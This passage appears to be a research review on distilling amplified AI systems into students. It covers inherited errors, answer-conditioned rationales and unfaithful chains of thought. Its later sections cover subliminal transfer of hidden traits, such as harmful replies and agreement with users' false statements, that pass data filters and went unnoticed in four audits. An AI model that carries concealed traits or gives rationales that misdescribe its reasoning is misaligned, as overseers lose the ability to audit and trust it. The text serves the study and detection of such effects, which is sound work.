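A solution shows what a good answer looks like but doesn't point to the fault in a particular attempt. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, used a weaker model's criticism as the teacher's context. Their motive was that people may soon have to supervise models whose work they can't fully check, and criticising an answer can be easier than producing or grading one. Each round has four steps:

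1. The strong model writes eight answers to a question, and the weak model criticises each one.
2. The strong model revises each answer in light of the criticism.
3. The trainer keeps a criticism only if the revised answer is correct and the criticism passes a check for relevance and usefulness.
4. A frozen copy of the strong model reads the criticism and scores the original answer token by token. The strong model trains to match those scores without seeing the criticism, using reverse KL.

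A 3.8-billion-parameter critic helped a 14-billion-parameter model on IFEval, which tests whether replies follow explicit instructions. When the larger model revised its answers using the criticism, its accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. After training, it reached 68.7% without criticism, keeping about two-thirds of the gain.

The results on graduate-level science questions were less stable. Another strong model rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the data but fell to 39.3% after ten. That test had only 121 questions. On both benchmarks, Jin and colleagues used the test questions to pick the checkpoints that gave the best scores.

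Bad criticism can make a model's answers worse. On a similar set of science questions, Jin and colleagues let a model revise four answers using one criticism chosen because it had earlier turned a right answer wrong. The chance that at least one of the four was right was 68%, compared with 75% for four answers with no criticism. The filter matters for this reason, but it requires knowing the correct answer. For an amplified system, the trainer could again use the system's own answer instead. The recorded subanswers would make it easier to write specific criticism, since a teacher that can see that s^6(1) = 4 can point to the sentence where a student wrote 3.

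Even accurate corrections may not change what a student does. In a small pilot, Qiu and Agarwal trained students directly on verified corrections of their errors. The students got better at predicting the corrections, but when they started from a mistake, they recovered less often than students trained by ordinary self-distillation. Replacing all the usual training with corrections lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the competition benchmarks by 7.3 points.

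### What a test with a decomposition tree would need

None of these experiments put a question-splitting system's transcript in the teacher's context. The structured guidance used by Zhao and colleagues is the most similar in content, but it is a single path of steps taken from a finished solution, with no separately answered subquestions. They also mention OPHSD, a 2026 method that uses a fixed procedure to help a model plan and then solve each problem, and distils the result into the same model working alone. This is closer to compressing an amplified system, although the procedure plans a solution and doesn't build a tree of answers.

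A trainer could adapt the 2026 controls to test a real tree. Five groups of students would train on the same questions, each with a teacher that reads something different: nothing extra, the final answer, the subquestions without their answers, the full transcript, or a transcript from another question. The trainer would have to use the same prompt format throughout, or a difference in thinking mode could look like a benefit of the transcript. The trainer would also need to strictly limit the length of the students' replies in training and testing. Otherwise, a student that had only learned to write out more of the system's reasoning could appear to have compressed it.

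For one-word answers, a teacher that sees the full transcript should do about as well as the last call's recorded probabilities, which take less compute to use. It would be more interesting to show the teacher only the subquestions. Tian and colleagues' larger students learned more from short hints than from full solutions, and a list of subquestions is a similar hint. The teacher would see how to approach the problem but would have to work out the answers itself, so its probabilities would depend less on facts that the student lacks.

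## Checking which errors and hidden traits the student inherits

A student that trains on more of a teacher's output can copy more of the teacher's faults. Some subanswers in a transcript may be wrong, and a rationale may not describe how the system reached its answer. The model behind the system may also have traits that don't show in anything it writes.

### Wrong subanswers

Errors accumulate quickly in a tree. The tree for the 63rd power has 31 answers, and if each has an independent 2% chance of introducing a new error, only 53% of trees contain no errors, so nearly half of the final answers may be wrong. The 16 answers at the bottom are still right 98% of the time. Subanswers from low in the tree are therefore more reliable training targets than final answers, and a rationale that covers the whole tree will often contain a mistake.

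Most distillation studies, including DAIS, discard records whose final answer is wrong. This filtering requires an answer key, which an amplified system may not have, so it matters how much training on wrong records harms the student.

Training on wrong solutions can do little harm to students that write out their reasoning. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had a 4-billion-parameter model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. They trained some students on only the 22,222 correct attempts and others on only the 25,778 wrong ones. The students trained on wrong attempts reached 97.7% of the others' accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. They also improved on the problems whose wrong solutions they had studied, in one case from about 13% to 35%. These students probably learned mainly how to organise a long solution. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning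 from Weak Supervision* (2025) reports a slightly larger benefit from filtering. One student scored 53.5% with correct traces, 50.3% with wrong ones and 50.0% with no filter. A direct-answer student doesn't write a solution, so it can't benefit in this way from a record whose answer is wrong.

The damage also depends on whether an error spreads. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, trained a small model to add numbers by writing out the steps. It still learned perfectly when they completed the working and then changed 70% of the digits in every example. Errors introduced during the calculation, which every later step built on, did much more damage even at lower rates. Students trained on answers alone were less robust to corrupted digits, and their accuracy fell roughly in line with the share of corrupted examples. A question-splitting system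 makes errors that spread, because a wrong subanswer can lead to the wrong next subquestion.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested something closer to a decomposition. A fixed rule split each question into two steps, naming the type of question and then finding the relevant fact in a supplied text. They gave students correct steps, incorrect steps or no steps, always with the correct final answer. The students given steps wrote them out before answering. The table shows the students' accuracy in percent.

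| Benchmark and student | Final answers only | Correct steps | Incorrect steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| MARCO QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on correct steps beat training on incorrect ones in only three of the six rows, and training on final answers alone beat training on correct steps in four. But the incorrect steps did affect what the students wrote. On CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B named the right type of question 20% of the time after training on incorrect steps, compared with 47% after training on correct ones. Good final answers are therefore weak evidence that the intermediate records were sound.

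In all these experiments, a wrong step was one part of a longer text. If the trainer instead turns each subanswer into its own training pair, a wrong subanswer becomes a wrong answer to a question someone may ask, so filtering probably matters more for those pairs than for rationales.

### Right answers with backward reasoning

Even with an answer key, a filter that checks only the final answer won't remove reasoning that a model wrote backwards from that answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured the harm from training on such reasoning. They had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems unaided, then gave it the correct answers and asked for reasoning that arrived at them. After discarding every solution with a wrong answer, they trained one copy of the model on the unaided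 solutions and another on the solutions written with the answers given.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy trained on unaided solutions scored 95.1%, almost the same as before training. The copy trained on backward solutions scored 78.9%. On the harder AIME problems, the two copies scored 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively. The backward solutions were shorter, but cutting the unaided solutions to the same length barely changed the result. Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice questions, where the student doesn't have to derive an answer.

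Backward solutions that gave the answer early were the worst to train on. A copy trained only on those that stated the answer within the first fifth of the reasoning scored 64.2%, while a copy trained on the rest scored 86.2%. Telling the model to reach the answer did more harm than showing it the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive the result first, the trained copy scored 90.7%.

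If a model turns the transcripts into prose, the trainer can avoid most of this risk by giving it the subquestions and subanswers in order and withholding the final answer. The trainer can easily check the resulting rationales by counting how many state the answer in their first fifth. Lee and colleagues' students all reasoned before answering, and the disease-prediction results suggest that backward rationales do less harm when the student writes them after the answer.

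### Repeated trees as a filter

Without an answer key, a trainer can run the system twice on each question and keep only the questions where the two answers match. Suppose the system is right 94% of the time and each question has eight possible answers. If its errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, the two runs agree on about 88% of questions, and fewer than one in 1,000 of the agreed answers is wrong.

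The filter does much worse when the runs share errors. Suppose instead that the system misreads 4% of questions the same way every time, and only the other 2 percentage points of error are random. The runs then agree on 96% of questions, but about 4.2% of the agreed answers are wrong, because the filter removes nearly all the random errors and none of the shared ones.

Results from a single model suggest that runs often share errors. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 72.9% of medical questions correctly with one answer per question and 74.7% when it took the most common of 64 answers, so voting left most of its errors in place. A filter should do somewhat better than a vote because it can drop questions on which the runs disagree, but it can't detect a mistake that nearly every run makes.

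Using different trees should reduce the overlap. One run could split s^13(1) into two sixth powers and a lookup, and another into a tenth power and a third power. One run could also use a different base model to answer the subquestions. The trainer should also check how many questions the filter removes at each depth, because it will remove more of the hard ones and leave the training set too easy. A reviewer can then estimate the remaining error rate by carefully checking a random sample. If the reviewer finds no mistakes in 200 records, the error rate is probably below 1.5%.

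### Whether a rationale reflects what drove the answer

Researchers call a rationale faithful when it reflects what led a model to its answer, which is different from a student's fidelity to its teacher. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes similar findings and notes that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) points out that a rationale can influence an answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it.

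An amplified system has an advantage here because its last call receives the recorded subanswers, though its answer may not depend on them. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) tested this in a system where models with different roles pass rationales to one another. When the researchers altered the rationale to conflict with the answer, the final answer changed on 12% of MuSiQue questions and 30% of 2Wiki questions. The system's judgement of whether the evidence supported its answer changed more often, on 42.5% of MuSiQue questions and 51% of 2Wiki questions.

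The same test works on a transcript and takes one extra call. In the transcript for s^13(1), the trainer can change the second subanswer from 3 to 5 and rerun the last call. Since s sends 5 to 2, the answer should change from 7 to 2. If it stays at 7, the last call didn't use the subanswer, and a rationale based on that transcript would teach the student an explanation the system didn't follow.

Whether a student's answers follow from its own rationales depends on how it was trained. *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation* (2024) measured how much better another model could predict an answer after reading the rationale. Prediction improved by 38.7 points with the teacher's rationales, by 35.3 with those of students trained to reason before answering, and by about 3 with those of students trained by Distilling Step-by-Step. *SCOTT* (2023)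 points out that nothing ties a rationale to the answer when the student writes the rationale afterwards or as a separate task. Both arrangements suit a student that has to answer directly, but users shouldn't treat the resulting rationales as explanations of its answers.

Writing the rationale first doesn't guarantee that its steps are true. In the medical experiment, training on a stronger model's reasoning raised the student's majority-vote accuracy from 74.7% to 84.4%. But the share of its steps that a language-model judge marked as wrong rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher. Even among questions the student answered correctly both before and after training, the share rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A clinical expert who reviewed 150 steps without knowing their source found the same ordering. A weaker student, Mistral-7B, made fewer wrong steps after training, so the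 problem may be limited to capable students. It may also be limited to tasks where a short answer gives little evidence about the reasoning.

When a student answers directly, without a rationale to inspect, the trainer can change the question's input and see whether the answer changes as it should. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) used pairs of scientific documents that call for different answers, and found that on-policy distillation improved students' answers but made the students less responsive to the evidence. For the permutation task, the trainer could swap two entries of s and check the student's new answer.

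### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a preference from training data that has nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
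2. Discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

In their own experiments with 10,000 lists, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% of answers in the best setting with the student's usual system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). But the same student named wolves only 12.9% of the time when tested without a system prompt, and the transfer disappeared when they updated all the weights instead of using LoRA.

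In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute that last point because they found transfer in a 160-million-parameter model with all its weights updated. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of students showed the teacher's preference more strongly than every control student, with a median rise of 35 percentage points. When the two had the same design but different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% did, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Transfer can therefore occur without a shared starting model, but it is much stronger with one. In iterated amplification, teacher and student come close to sharing a starting model, since recent copies of the student answer the teacher's subquestions.

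### Why a shared starting model matters

Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after it acquires the trait. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs on any input differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix showing how fast each output changes with each weight. A student that minimises the squared difference takes its first step in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and Δ is

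Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. To a first approximation, imitating the teacher on any input either moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or moves them at right angles to that direction. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, points out that this settles whether a trait can transfer but not how much of it will. A student with different starting weights isn't separated from the teacher by Δ alone, so the argument doesn't apply.

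The proof covers a single training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the pattern lasts through training. They gave a small network ten outputs for recognising digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trained on digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits, where guessing would give 10%.

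The student's updates pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from every update, digit accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

### Soft targets against sampled text

A richer training target can pass on traits that sampled text doesn't. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a skill that no model could have learned beforehand. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to ordinary requests, with all digits removed. When a student was trained on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The predictions of a student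 trained on the sampled words explained none of it. Sampled text did strengthen an existing skill, however. Accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60% after training on unrelated answers from a teacher that scored 95%.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) compared the signals for a more worrying trait, the tendency to give harmful or untruthful replies. Their teachers gave such replies to 83% of test questions on average, while the students did so for about 7% before training. The table shows the students' rates after training on two kinds of prompt. For the general prompts, the researchers removed harmful replies from the teacher's text.

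| Training signal | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's sampled text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Student's own text, scored by the teacher | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Teacher's text with full distributions | 71.5% | 31.8% |

With general prompts, sampled text passed on almost four-fifths as much of the trait as full distributions did. Switching to mathematics problems reduced transfer much more than switching from full distributions to sampled text did. This held for every training signal, even though the students saw over six times as many examples. The choice of questions can therefore matter more than the choice between soft and hard targets. Removing harmful replies from the student's own text before the teacher scored it didn't reduce transfer.

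Discarding part of the teacher's distribution may not prevent hidden traits from transferring. Tang and colleagues found that transfer was strongest when they kept only the teacher's 5 to 30 most probable tokens. Madl removed a name from the training loss, but the student's probability of producing it still rose to 0.40 on average because related tokens carried the preference.

All these students trained on passages of text or lists of numbers. A one-word answer can reveal much less about a teacher's traits, particularly when the question has only one right answer. Final answers alone may therefore pass on less than any signal in the table, but they could still carry a bias if the teacher's preferences affect which answers it gives.

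### When fuller copying is desirable

If the teacher is trustworthy, the same effect can be useful. Askin and colleagues trained students to give harmful replies, then distilled well-behaved teachers into them using ordinary prompts. All three signals brought the students close to the original model's behaviour. Soft targets and rationales might likewise pass on judgement that rarely shows in final answers, such as how cautiously the teacher treats an ethical question. A trainer who discards soft targets and rationales to block hidden faults may lose this judgement too.

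The decision therefore depends on how well the trainer knows the teacher. If people have closely examined the system's models, there is a good case for training the student on more of its output. If one of those models comes from an unknown source, a student built on a different base model and trained only on checked final answers is safer, though it may need more examples.

### Reducing and detecting hidden transfer

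*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) studied traits that pass through rationales. The researchers told teacher models to favour an animal, had them write solutions to school mathematics problems, and removed wrong answers and any mention of the animal. Across five student models trained on the remaining solutions, the average probability of naming that animal still rose by 3.3 percentage points, and one student's rose by 13.3.

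One remedy, liminal training, penalizes the student for moving away from its original token probabilities. The penalty is strongest during the first pass through the data and then fades to zero. It cut the average rise to 0.9 points, while the gain in mathematics fell only from 23.0 to 22.2 points. Llama-3-8B lost more, about 7 points of accuracy. Paraphrasing the data and freezing early layers worked less consistently.

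In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, liminal training hardly helped, and the student still recognised 49% of digits. The training slowed the transfer early on, but the student caught up as the penalty faded. Some other defences remove the direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to the trait, but *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that these require knowing the trait in advance.

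A trainer can look for unexpected traits by training a control student on the same questions, with answers from an unmodified copy of the base model, and then comparing the two students on a wide range of unrelated questions. The tests should include the system prompt used in training, since Nief and colleagues' students often showed the trait only with that prompt. Testing at several points during training also helps, because Yanagisawa and colleagues saw preferences rise and then fall.

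Passing every test doesn't rule out a trait that nobody tested for. Madl found that a tendency to agree with users' false statements passed to students at about 63% of its strength in the teacher, and four separate audits missed it. The trainer should also test the models inside the amplified system, because a trait is usually stronger there than in the student.
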